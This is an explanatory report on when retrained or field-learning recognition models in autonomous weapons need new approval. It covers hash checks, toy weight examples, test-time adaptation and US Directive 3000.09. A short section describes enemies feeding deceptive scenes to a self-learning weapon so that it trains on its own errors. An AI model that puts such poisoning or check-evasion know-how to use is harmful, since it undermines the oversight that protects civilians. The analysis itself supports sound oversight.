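# Approving Autonomous Weapons That Learn or Are Retrained After Fielding

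## What is approved, and what changes when a weapon learns

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. This definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, and most writers on the subject use a similar one. A person usually chooses the kind of target beforehand. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* gives the example of a system designed to search for and destroy enemy tanks. Before a force fields an autonomous weapon, engineers test it and lawyers check that the force can use it lawfully. In the United States, some autonomous weapons also need approval from top Pentagon officials.

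All of these people examine a particular version of the weapon. That was enough for a rifle or a shell because, as a barrister's commentary from Pump Court Chambers points out, the weapon didn't change between the examination and its use in war. An autonomous weapon depends on software, much of which comes from machine learning, in which engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. Training on more examples can change the program again. A weapon that keeps learning after fielding, or that receives retrained software every few weeks, no longer matches what the approvers examined. Armed forces still want weapons that can learn or be retrained, because enemies change how they look.

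*Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, describes a May 2025 symposium where lawyers and technical experts worked through such a case. In the scenario, an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the friendly force's sensors stop recognising the tanks as military objectives. The force needs a software update and may need it within hours, since the enemy can change the disguise again. The participants were mainly interested in when such an update requires a new legal review.

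The scenario is hypothetical, but it resembles what Russia did in autumn 2023, when it began laying car tyres over the wings of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at its Engels air base. A year later Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. Her colleague Michael Foster was more careful about Russia's motive, calling it "presumed" in DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*. Neither official named a weapon that had missed because of the tyres. Moore was concerned that if retraining takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. At the time, her command was looking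 for tools that would let its own staff build a recognition model in seven days or less.

### How a trained model recognises a tank

A digital image is a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each point. A recognition model is a long calculation on those numbers. For each object it finds, it produces a position, a label such as "tank" or "lorry", and a score for how strongly the image fits the label. The calculation is mostly multiplication and addition, repeated in layers, and the numbers it multiplies by are called weights. Even a model small enough for a cheap drone typically has millions of them.

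Training software sets the model's weights. It runs the model on images that people have labelled, measures how far the output is from the correct label, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. After training, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again. Ukraine's first-person-view drones, small craft that a pilot flies through a video feed, carry models of this kind. DroneXL (2026) reported that the Ukrainian firms Odd Systems and The Fourth Law built their models with YOLO ("you only look once"), an open-source framework for computer vision. An operator spots a target on the feed and engages the system, and the drone flies the final approach.

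A toy model with three weights is enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose that each object in view already has three marks between 0 and 1: one for a long gun barrel, one for the outline of a tank and one for tracks. The model multiplies each mark by its weight, adds up the results and reports a tank if the total reaches a threshold of 0.70. (The figures are invented, and a real model works out its own features, which seldom have names.)

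A bare tank has marks of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. With weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, it scores 0.45 + 0.27 + 0.16 = 0.88, and the model reports it. Tyres placed on the tank distort its outline and hide part of its tracks, so the marks fall to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. The score falls to 0.56, and the model misses the tank. A civilian lorry carrying a long pipe has marks of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.0 and scores 0.57, and the model correctly does not report it.

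Retraining on pictures of tyre-covered tanks would move weight away from the outline, which no longer helps, and towards the barrel and tracks. Here are two results it might give:

| Version | Weights (barrel, outline, tracks) | Bare tank | Tank with tyres | Lorry with pipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Retrained A | 0.80, 0.00, 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
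| Retrained B | 0.75, 0.00, 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.725 | 0.675 |

Both retrained versions find the disguised tank. Version A also reports the lorry as a tank, a mistake the approved version did not make. The only difference between A and B is a shift of 0.05 from one weight to another.

### The approved version and its digest

The approved version includes the model's weights, the code that prepares each image and acts on the model's output, the settings (here, the threshold of 0.70) and the list of targets the weapon may attack. The approvers also attach conditions of use, such as the terrain, weather and type of operation that the tests covered. The same weights can perform differently with a new camera. Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukraine's drones for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield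 data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) that images from a high-flying reconnaissance drone may be unsuitable for training a low-flying attack drone, and that the type of camera also makes a difference.

A program can take a digest, or hash, of any part of the approved version that exists as a computer file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any length into a 64-character fingerprint. For example, if a model has a single weight, stored as a text file containing only the character 7, the file's SHA-256 digest begins 7902699b. If the weight changes to 8, the digest begins 2c624232, and if it changes to 9, the digest begins 19581e27. These digests don't show that 8 is closer to 7 than 9 is. Even in a file with millions of weights, changing the last decimal place of one weight gives a completely different digest. Two different files could in principle share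 a digest, but there are about 10^77 possible digests, and nobody has published such a pair for SHA-256.

A computer checks the weapon by recalculating the digest from the files on it and comparing the result with the digest on record. If the two match, the weapon holds the files that the engineers tested, provided that nobody has tampered with the part that does the calculating. If they differ, something has changed, but the comparison does not show whether the change affects the weapon's decisions. Writing the weight 7 as 7.0 would change the digest without altering any decision. Retrained versions A and B would both fail the check, even though only A mistakes the lorry for a tank. To find such an error, someone has to test the changed version or rely on other checks that record where it came from and how it behaves. Ukraine encrypts the guidance models it installs so that Russia cannot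 easily copy them from captured drones, but encryption does not establish that anyone approved them.

A weapon can also become less reliable while its digest still matches. Tyres on the enemy's tanks alter no file on the weapon, so a drone in the West Point scenario would pass the check and still miss its target. The same is true if a commander sends the drone into terrain that the tests never covered. Shelby Pierson, a former head of analysis at the US agency for satellite and aerial imagery, warns that models trained on fixed datasets "risk rapid obsolescence" as enemies modify their equipment and use deception. Pierson's *Sensing the Threat* (2026) is mostly about imagery analysts' work, but the warning appears in a passage on targeting, where telling a T-72 tank from a T-90 can matter. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Bondar's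 CSIS study, similarly concludes from interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers that recognition models need continuous data from the front to stay accurate.

### Four kinds of change

A force can change a fielded weapon in four ways, each further from the approved version than the last. It can adjust settings without changing the model's weights, retrain the weights centrally, let a single platform update its own weights, or let platforms share what they learn. Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows forces adjusting mission settings and retraining centrally for fielded weapons. Retraining on the device is experimental, and the evidence for it concerns sensors. Shared learning is still at the stage of research projects and company announcements, and its use in a weapon remains hypothetical.

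**New settings, same weights.** An operator or a unit's technician can change an adjustable parameter in minutes. In the toy model, lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.55 brings back the tank with tyres, which scores 0.56, but also lets in the lorry, which scores 0.57. Because the weights are fixed, engineers can find this out before the weapon leaves the factory by running them at every setting the force might use. Approvers can also record a digest for each permitted settings file in advance, while the digest of the weights stays the same. But the number of files grows quickly. A threshold that moves in steps of 0.01 from 0.50 to 0.90 has 41 values; add ten types of target that the operator can switch on or off, and there are nearly 42,000 combinations. Beyond a certain point, engineers can test only a sample.

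The area a weapon searches is one example of a mission setting. In a recent case, crews launch Ukraine's Hornet drones towards a designated area, and the drones then identify and track targets on their own, according to experts cited in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). It is not clear from the article whether crews can also change the recognition threshold.

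**Weights retrained centrally.** A developer or a government team trains a new version away from the weapon, tests it and sends it out as an update. The team can do all its testing before release. Once training has finished, the approvers can record the new version's digest, and every weapon that receives the update can check its copy against it. In effect, the force replaces one approved version with another.

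Ukraine provides the best-documented case. Breaking Defense reported that companies assemble datasets from the military's collection, often for one sector of the front and one type of drone, and train their models on government computers. Only the finished model leaves those computers, to be installed on drones. The models are small, so developers can retrain them quickly. This was still a niche in 2024, when Bondar could confirm AI guidance on 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine put under contract. The supply of data has grown since. The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* reported in March 2026 that Ukraine had begun giving allies and companies access to constantly updated combat images. By October, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*, drones along the front were generating more than 50,000 video streams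 a month, and new training data arrived daily. This doesn't mean that the weapons are updated daily, and it is harder to establish how thoroughly anyone tests each new version before crews load it.

The US Navy has tried the same approach under water. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reported that in an exercise in autumn 2023 the Navy cut the time needed to update target-recognition models on unmanned underwater vehicles from six months to a few days. That is still slower than the hours the tyre scenario may allow.

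Most of the Ukrainian evidence concerns weapons that are not fully autonomous. In the drones that Bondar studied, a person selects the target and the software flies only the last 100 to 1,000 metres. Her March 2025 study found that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". Nick Brown of Janes, a defence intelligence company, has since told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them". If no person confirms each target, the Hornet meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Entrepreneur Went From Gadgets To Attack Drones* reports that Odd Systems is testing drones that fly a programmed route and strike targets identified from a database. Kakissis (2026) describes the technology on both sides of the war in *Both Russia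 and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*. The Hornet's makers trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, but Brown does not say how often they replace the model. Central retraining is therefore well documented for weapons whose targets a person picks, and less so for those that pick their own.

**Weights updated on one platform.** In on-platform learning, software on the weapon adjusts the model's weights using data from the weapon's sensors. An operator may supply the correct labels, or the software may treat the model's own predictions as correct, which can reinforce its mistakes. Engineers can test the learning method before fielding, but nobody can test the resulting weights or approve their digest beforehand, because the weights depend on data the sensors have not yet collected. Ten drones that start with identical weights may have ten different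 sets after a week.

The closest recent military example is a contract for a demonstration. In June 2026 the trade outlet Unmanned Systems Technology (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had hired two companies, Vizgard and Syzygy Integration, to retrain counter-drone models directly on the devices that run them. Operators would flag poor performance and deploy a retrained model within hours, as fast as the tyre scenario requires. The work concerns sensors that detect and classify drones. It also leaves a pause between training and deployment, when somebody could run a test and record a digest. A weapon that learned continuously would have no such pause unless its designers built one in. In a separate notice, Unmanned Systems Technology (2026) described tools from Sightline Intelligence that let users retrain field-deployed models with their own mission data. Those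 tools rely on standard training workflows for graphics processors, so they may amount to central retraining carried out closer to the front. The claims about them come from the manufacturer.

Civilian researchers are still working on catastrophic forgetting, a basic problem with this kind of learning. A model that learns a new class of object can get worse at recognising the old ones. For example, a drone might learn to find tanks with tyres and begin to miss bare ones. *Learning on the Fly* (2026) addresses the problem for indoor drones with a dataset of 14,400 video frames, and compares three methods that replay old examples while the model learns new classes.

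**Learning shared among platforms.** In federated learning, each platform trains on its own data and shares the changes to its weights, but not its images. A server or the platforms themselves then combine the changes, often by averaging, into a model that none of the platforms has used before. In the toy example, suppose one drone has learned version A and another still carries the approved weights. Averaging their weights gives 0.65, 0.15 and 0.20, so the tank with tyres scores 0.65, and the combined model misses a tank that the drone with version A could find. If all the changes pass through a server, a team can test the combined version there, record its digest and release it much like a central update. If the platforms combine their weights directly during a mission, the combined version can be tested only after the change, and there is no digest to approve in advance.

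Despite its headline, Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* describes no weapon that changes its own weights in combat. It covers a partnership, announced in 2026, between the Swedish company Scaleout and the French company AI Verse to train and improve models for counter-drone and surveillance work. It also covers Scaleout's FEDAIR project, part of a NATO innovation programme, which is investigating federated learning across networks of drones and sensors.

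## Deciding whether a weapon should adapt in the field

When a weapon's recognition model no longer finds its targets, the force using it has to replace the model, change its settings or stop relying on it. If the force wants new weights, it must also decide whether to wait for a tested update from a central team or let the weapon learn from its own sensor data.

### Why forces want weapons that adapt

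In June 2026 pictures emerged of Russian military trucks painted with zebra stripes. Ukrainian drones were attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the paint makes the vehicles look different from the images the drones' models were trained on. People can still recognise the trucks easily, but a model needs retraining on thousands of images of painted vehicles, Humphreys said, and the Russians can then change the paint so that it needs retraining again. A truck with black-and-white swirls had already appeared. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative for military technology, said that Ukraine was continuously adapting too but declined to give specifics, so it is unclear whether its updates keep pace with the changes in paint.

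Russia also uses decoys, and has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. Ukrainian officials say their recognition software tells real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). Russia can then try to imitate each of those cues.

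Ships also face opponents that adapt. When Houthi forces in Yemen began attacking vessels in the Red Sea, one US Navy captain was most surprised by how quickly they adapted and improved on earlier attempts, according to Janes' *US Navy officials note Houthi ability to adapt tactics in Red Sea*.

A frozen model can also lose accuracy without enemy interference. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested an image classifier on small pictures of ten kinds of object, degraded by noise, blur, fog and other distortions. It classified 86.9 per cent of the pictures correctly under the mildest distortions and 56.5 per cent under the most severe.

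The danger of a frozen model to civilians is less certain. The zebra stripes mainly protect Russian trucks, since a drone that fails to recognise a truck leaves it alone. Civilians are in more danger if the model mistakes their vehicles for military ones, or if a crew that keeps missing targets lowers the threshold, as when the lorry passed the lowered threshold in the toy model. Retraining can also endanger civilians. Ukraine's drones attack trucks on roads that civilians share, and Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy warned that a model trained on military buses must not extend the label to school buses. An approver needs to know how often each version misses a target and, separately, how often it reports a civilian object as one, because overall accuracy could rise even as the risk to civilians rose.

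The Pentagon has made adaptation an official aim. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters for drones and other robotic systems. He said Ukraine had shown the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that he also wants to develop, test and modify autonomous systems at the pace of war. A memo of 30 November lists "operationalize adaptation" as part of the command's mission and sets a target of October 2027 for initial capability, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

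The command was still only a concept when Hegseth announced it, and National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that some of the powers he wants for it may need new legislation. The plans are good evidence that the Pentagon wants faster change, but most of them concern how it buys equipment. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said in September 2026 that new technology can overtake a drone before the force has finished buying it (quoted in Ryan, 2026, *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*). The project's leaders intend to pick systems through competitions, exercises and combat, with companies working directly with military units, according to MeriTalk. A force could do all of this with weapons whose weights stay fixed between updates.

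### How fast a central team can work

The US Navy has published before-and-after times for central retraining. Its Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), which was behind the exercise of autumn 2023, began in 2022 to keep recognition models current for underwater vehicles that hunt mines. The project cut retraining time from six months to a few days. Defense Daily reported this as a 97 per cent reduction, a figure from the Defense Innovation Unit, which ran the project with the Navy. A commander told Verdict that the team had trained the new models against "an expanded threat environment".

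Other accounts give different times. Domino Data Lab, which supplies the project's main software platform, says in *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs* that retraining fell from 12 months to 6 days and deployment to the vehicles from 6 months to 6 days. If the two stages follow one another, the whole cycle takes up to 12 days. Defense and Munitions reported two weeks for each stage. A 97 per cent cut from six months leaves five or six days, which is closer to Domino's deployment figure than to two weeks. All the figures measure speed rather than how many mines the new models find, and they come from organisations with an interest in the project's success.

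The Navy has kept paying for the work. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported one award, and Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* (2026) reported another, worth $99.7 million. The second deal is meant to help the Navy's mine-hunting vehicles learn to recognise unfamiliar mines in days. The Navy wants to use them in the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran has mined.

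Ships in the Red Sea also relied on a central team. It studied every shootdown since October 2023, and by March 2024 the Navy and Lockheed Martin had fielded software updates for destroyers, according to Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024). Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, head of Naval Surface Forces, said in January 2025 that retrieving and analysing a ship's data after the first engagement had taken about 40 days. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance quotes him as saying it now took 48 hours, plus a few more for final checks. Ships had used this feedback loop 55 times in 15 months, or about once every eight days, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025). The loop carried tactical advice as well as software, so it is better evidence of how fast data and updates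 can travel than of how fast a team can retrain a model.

The value of a fast update depends on how long the enemy keeps a disguise. Suppose, as an invented example, that each disguise lasts 14 days. If a tested central update reaches the weapons 6 days after a disguise appears, they can recognise the target for the remaining 8. An update that took 180 days would not help, because the enemy would have changed disguise about a dozen times by then. A weapon that retrained itself in one day could recognise the target 5 days sooner than with the central update, provided that it met enough examples in that day and learned the right thing from them. If the enemy changed disguise every 5 days, the central update would always come too late.

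Much of the case for adaptation therefore supports faster central retraining. Justifying learning on the weapon itself also requires showing that a tested update cannot arrive in time.

### When an update cannot arrive

Advocates of adaptation often cite lost communication links as a reason for it. Jamming, terrain and distance can all cut a drone off from its operator, and most of today's unmanned systems then crash or drift off course, as Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). Their remedy is autonomy, which lets a drone navigate and find its target unaided, but a drone can do that with fixed weights. The need for learning in the field depends on whether updates can reach the weapon, and a crew can often load one before launch, while the weapon is out of the jammer's range.

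Bondar and Mande also warn that Russia is "learning from every engagement" with its autonomous systems. That phrase could describe engineers who study each attack and then rebuild the drone, so it is not evidence that Russian drones retrain themselves.

In some cases, people cannot update a weapon in time. An underwater vehicle might patrol out of contact for weeks while the mines or decoys around it change. An enemy might also change tactics several times during one battle, faster than any team could respond. But if updates cannot reach a weapon, usually nobody can correct it either. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group, noted that drones with machine learning still needed people to modify and train their models for new environments. If those people are out of contact, the weapon has to determine on its own which of its detections were right.

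A weapon that adapts in the field also has less data to learn from. Ukraine's central collection draws on tens of thousands of video streams a month, while a single drone may see only a handful of striped trucks. A model learns less from many frames of one truck than from pictures of many trucks. Where operators are present, as in the counter-drone work by Vizgard and Syzygy Integration, they can at least supply correct labels.

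A force can also go without an update for a while by withdrawing the weapon, restricting it to places where the old model still works, or requiring a person to confirm each target. Each option makes the weapon less useful in the meantime. A ship under missile attack cannot wait for a better model, but a drone looking for supply trucks can usually come back another day.

### What happens when a model trains itself

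A model that learns from its own predictions can reinforce its mistakes. Retrained version A of the toy model, for example, mistakes the lorry with a pipe for a tank. Suppose that whenever the model reports a tank, the software treats the report as true and pushes the score towards 1. The software raises each weight by half the gap between the score and 1, multiplied by the object's mark for that feature.

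The lorry scores 0.72, which leaves a gap of 0.28. The update multiplies half that gap, 0.14, by each of the lorry's marks (0.9, 0.4 and 0.0) and adds the results to the weights. This changes the weights from 0.80, 0.00 and 0.20 to 0.926, 0.056 and 0.20, and the lorry now scores 0.86. Another lorry with a shorter pipe has marks of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.0. Before the update it scored 0.64, below the threshold of 0.70. It now scores 0.76, so the model mistakes it for a tank too, and the software can train on both mistakes.

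*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) calls a gradual build-up of such errors drift and a rapid one collapse. A collapsed model gives almost every object one of a few labels. Two experiments from 2026 give an idea of when this happens. Both concern test-time adaptation, in which software updates a model during use from unlabelled images.

Guha Majumdar and Saha compared their frozen classifier with three adapting versions under 75 conditions (15 kinds of distortion at five levels of severity), using 10,000 images for each. One method, TENT, which adjusts a small set of weights to make the model's predictions more confident, raised average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. On the worst condition, accuracy rose from 27 to 67 per cent. Each method also made the model worse in six or seven conditions, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog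 or contrast where the frozen model was already at least 90 per cent accurate. These losses were small, such as TENT's 1.1 points under the mildest change in brightness. In a separate run of 256 batches without a reset, none of the methods collapsed.

One of the three methods gained 12.2 points without training any weights. It only recalculated the averages that the model uses to normalise its internal signals, so most of the benefit in this experiment didn't depend on new weights. An approver would still have to treat this as a change in behaviour, because the label the model gives an image can then depend on the other images that arrive with it.

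*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports much worse results on longer and harder streams of images, which ran for up to 110,000 batches and changed gradually from one distortion to the next. On the hardest streams, a frozen image model was right 14.8 per cent of the time. Using an adaptation method called ETA with no safeguard lowered accuracy to 1.2 per cent. Resetting all the weights to their original values at fixed intervals raised it to 23.3 per cent. The paper's own method, which resets only part of the model when its predictions bunch into too few classes, reached 24.5 per cent with ETA and 28.1 per cent with another adaptation method. On the easiest streams, it raised accuracy from the frozen model's 54.9 per cent to about 61 per cent.

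The two studies differ in images, models and length of run, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. Given both, a short, successful trial is weak evidence that a weapon can adapt safely for months. Resets clearly help, and they require a protected copy of the original weights. But on the hardest streams, even the best method was wrong more than seven times in ten. The warning sign, a model that reports only a few classes, is also ambiguous, because a drone over a tank column should report mostly tanks. Lim and colleagues accept that without labels nobody can be sure whether the model or the scene is one-sided. In their tests unnecessary resets did little harm, because resetting a model that leaned towards a few classes helped it in the long run.

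Even with correct labels, a model that learns new classes can lose its ability to recognise old ones, because all its classes depend on the same weights. This is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026) tested 18 ways of preventing it, with funding from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their model had to learn 54 radar waveforms, the signal patterns that help a receiver identify a radar, in ten successive groups. They scored it with F1, which falls when the model misses a waveform or reports the wrong one. The results below are for a single pass through the data.

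| How the model learned | Final F1 score |
|---|---|
| New group only, no protection | 21.2% |
| New group plus a small store of old examples | 57.1–59.1% |
| Best of the 18 methods, which blocks updates that would worsen results on stored examples | 62.8% |
| All data so far, at every stage | 68.1% |

The store held 5,120 examples, only about 1 per cent of the training data, so limited memory on a weapon would not necessarily rule out this method. However, the signals were synthetic, and these scores come from an easier version of the task, in which the software gives the model each signal's group. A weapon would seldom have that information. Without it, a store of old examples closed only 46 to 55 per cent of the gap between the unprotected model and the one that trained on everything, compared with 77 to 88 per cent in the easier version.

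A central team that keeps its old data can retrain the model on old and new images together. If it trains only on the latest images, the model can still forget what it learned earlier, and the team has to rely on regression tests to find those losses before release.

Good examples are scarce for everyone. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) reports that common targets greatly outnumber rare ones in collections of radar images, which biases models towards the common classes. Small datasets can still be useful. *Mine-JEPA* (2026) describes a sonar model that was first trained on only 1,170 unlabelled images and then matched or beat DINOv3, a much more general vision model, at classifying mine-like objects. But the same training sometimes made stronger models worse. A team can detect this before release, but a vehicle at sea may have no labelled images that would reveal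 it.

An enemy who knows that a weapon learns from what it sees can choose what to show it. A painted outline of an aircraft might waste one missile, but if a weapon that survived the encounter treated its mistake as a correct label, the error would affect later decisions too. Central retraining is also somewhat vulnerable, because its images come from the same battlefield. But a central team can compare reports from different units, remove doubtful examples and test the result on images the enemy did not influence, most of which a weapon cannot do on its own.

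Crews learn in training how a weapon behaves, including the conditions in which it fails. If ten drones then learn separately in the field, a crew that knows one may wrongly expect the other nine to behave the same way. A central update also changes how drones behave, but the change is the same on every drone, and the force can brief its crews beforehand.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when a weapon learns on the platform than when it receives a central update, which somebody has approved. Engineers designed the learning method, an official approved it and a commander sent the weapon out, but none of them saw the weights it was using when it made the mistake. Some scholars conclude that such weapons are unlawful because people cannot meaningfully control them. Hua (2020) disagrees in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, accepting that learning weapons are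 hard to predict and understand, but arguing that they might one day protect civilians better than weapons under close human control, because designers could set them to minimise civilian harm. Requiring human approval in every case could give up that benefit.

One of Hua's examples is AlphaGo Zero, which became better than any human at the board game Go by playing against itself. Every game of Go ends with a known winner, and the program could play as many games as it needed. A weapon rarely receives a reliable count of the civilians it has harmed, and each mistake it makes while learning could kill someone. Hua's argument would be much stronger for a weapon that learned in simulation and that a team could test before use, but that would be central retraining rather than adaptation in the field.

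### Five questions for an approver

An approver can decide most cases by asking these questions in order, with figures from recent operations wherever they exist.

1. How long does a change in the enemy's equipment, or in the weapon's surroundings, usually last?
2. How long does central retraining take, from the first recorded failure to a tested version that is ready to install? If this is much shorter than the answer to question 1, the weapon doesn't need to learn for itself.
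3. Can the update reach the weapon in time, by radio or at a base? If it can and the delay lies in the training, the force should speed up the training.
4. What would a wrong engagement cost, and what would it cost to hold fire? If holding fire is cheap, a weapon that no longer recognises its surroundings should do that.
5. Does anyone find out about errors from a source other than the model itself, including the targets it missed? If not, the weights should stay fixed.

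There is a case for on-platform learning only when an update would come too late, holding fire would have serious consequences, and independent feedback is available. Even then, the approver needs evidence that the learning method works for the full length of the mission.

The model weights in a ship's missile defence system should stay fixed between central updates, and the crew can adjust permitted settings in the meantime. The threat can change within weeks, but the Red Sea campaign suggests that analysis can often keep up while the ship's links to headquarters hold. In the six to nine hours before a Houthi attack, the destroyer USS Stockdale used analysis from headquarters at least three times to adjust its radar and tactics, according to Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, quoted by Defense One (2025). People made those adjustments without needing to retrain a model. A stronger enemy might cut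 the links, and the ship could then be lost if it held fire. That is the best argument for letting its system learn, but a wrong shot could bring down an airliner or a friendly aircraft. The system would also have little data to learn from. Cooper's command counted about 170 attacks on US warships in 15 months, so one cut-off ship might see only a few.

**An undersea mine-hunting sensor** faces new surroundings whenever its vehicle moves to a different seabed. Marine life and clutter in coastal waters make recognition worse, according to the Navy SBIR research notice *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*. Communication links are poor under water, but a crew can load a new model between dives, and Project AMMO's update time of days or weeks may be short enough for a longer clearance operation. The sensor attacks nothing. A false alarm wastes time, while a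 missed mine could lead to the loss of a ship. Feedback on false alarms is good because divers or cameras can inspect whatever the sensor reports, but a missed mine may remain unknown until something hits it. The sensor is therefore the most suitable of the three for a trial of on-platform learning, provided the learning model can add objects to the inspection list but never remove one that the approved version reported.

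A **loitering munition** is a drone that searches an area for a target and destroys itself in the attack. Russia's change from stripes to swirls suggests that camouflage may last only days or weeks, and there is no public figure for how long Ukraine needs to make an update. Even if central retraining is too slow, learning in flight would hardly help. The munition meets few vehicles before it strikes, and whatever it has learned is destroyed with it unless it has a link to send the changes home. It also cannot inspect the result of its own strike. A mistake on a road shared with civilians could kill people, but if the munition misses a truck, another drone may get a chance later. The force should load the latest tested version before launch and require a person to choose the target when the vehicles no longer resemble those in the tests. Brave1's spokesman says that a human always authorises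 Ukraine's drone strikes, although Nick Brown's account of the Hornet leaves some doubt about whether anyone confirms each target.

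## Deciding whether a change needs a new US senior review

After a team retrains a weapon's model, someone has to decide whether the weapon's existing approval covers the new version. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires senior review of certain autonomous weapons and another senior review if one of them later changes enough, but it doesn't specify how much change is enough.

### Which text is in force

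The current public text of Directive 3000.09 dates from January 2023, but President Donald Trump has ordered an update. On 5 June 2026, he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. CSIS reports that the memo gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and requires annual reviews after that.

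The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Pentagon had still not published a new version at the end of that month, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that draws on The Washington Post. No newer version had been found by 4 December 2026. The Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, so an approver should check its directives website before relying on the 2023 version.

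Some signs point towards a revised directive that makes fielding easier, but they do not show what the Pentagon will do with the rule on modified weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum, quoting its aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego feared that a rushed update would cut back testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that an enemy might provoke such incidents by manipulating weapons fielded in haste. At talks in Geneva in September, American and Russian diplomats had several provisions removed from a draft United Nations text on autonomous weapons, including requirements that the weapons work predictably and that a person check targets identified by AI before an attack. Adevărul suggests that this may show how Washington will treat its own rules.

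Yearly reviews would also create a difficulty, because officials might approve a weapon under one edition of the directive and receive a retrained version under the next, which might have a different test for whether that version needs review. The record of an approval should therefore state which edition applied.

### Who approves, and which weapons are exempt

The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires two rounds of approval. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

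Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B for the largest programmes and after a preliminary design review for the rest. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use. This includes giving a unit a prototype for that purpose, but not tests, exercises or experiments. According to SOFREP, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, said the policy does not cover laboratory work or field experiments.

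Four kinds of use are exempt from senior review. The examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the directive.

| Exempt use | Example | A change that would end the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon engages only targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected | A drone that homes in on the tank its pilot picked | An update that lets the drone attack any tank it finds |
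| Under an operator's supervision, the weapon defends a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, engaging only equipment | A ship's missile defence system | A new mode for attacking launchers on shore |
| Under an operator's supervision, the weapon defends a deployed uncrewed vehicle or vessel, engaging only equipment | A gun that protects an uncrewed patrol boat from drones | The addition of people to its targets |
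| The weapon uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | A jammer that cuts a drone's radio link | The addition of a gun |

Of the three systems discussed earlier, the ship's missile defence system is exempt from senior review as long as an operator supervises it. The loitering munition needs review if it picks its own targets. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to the mine-hunting sensor.

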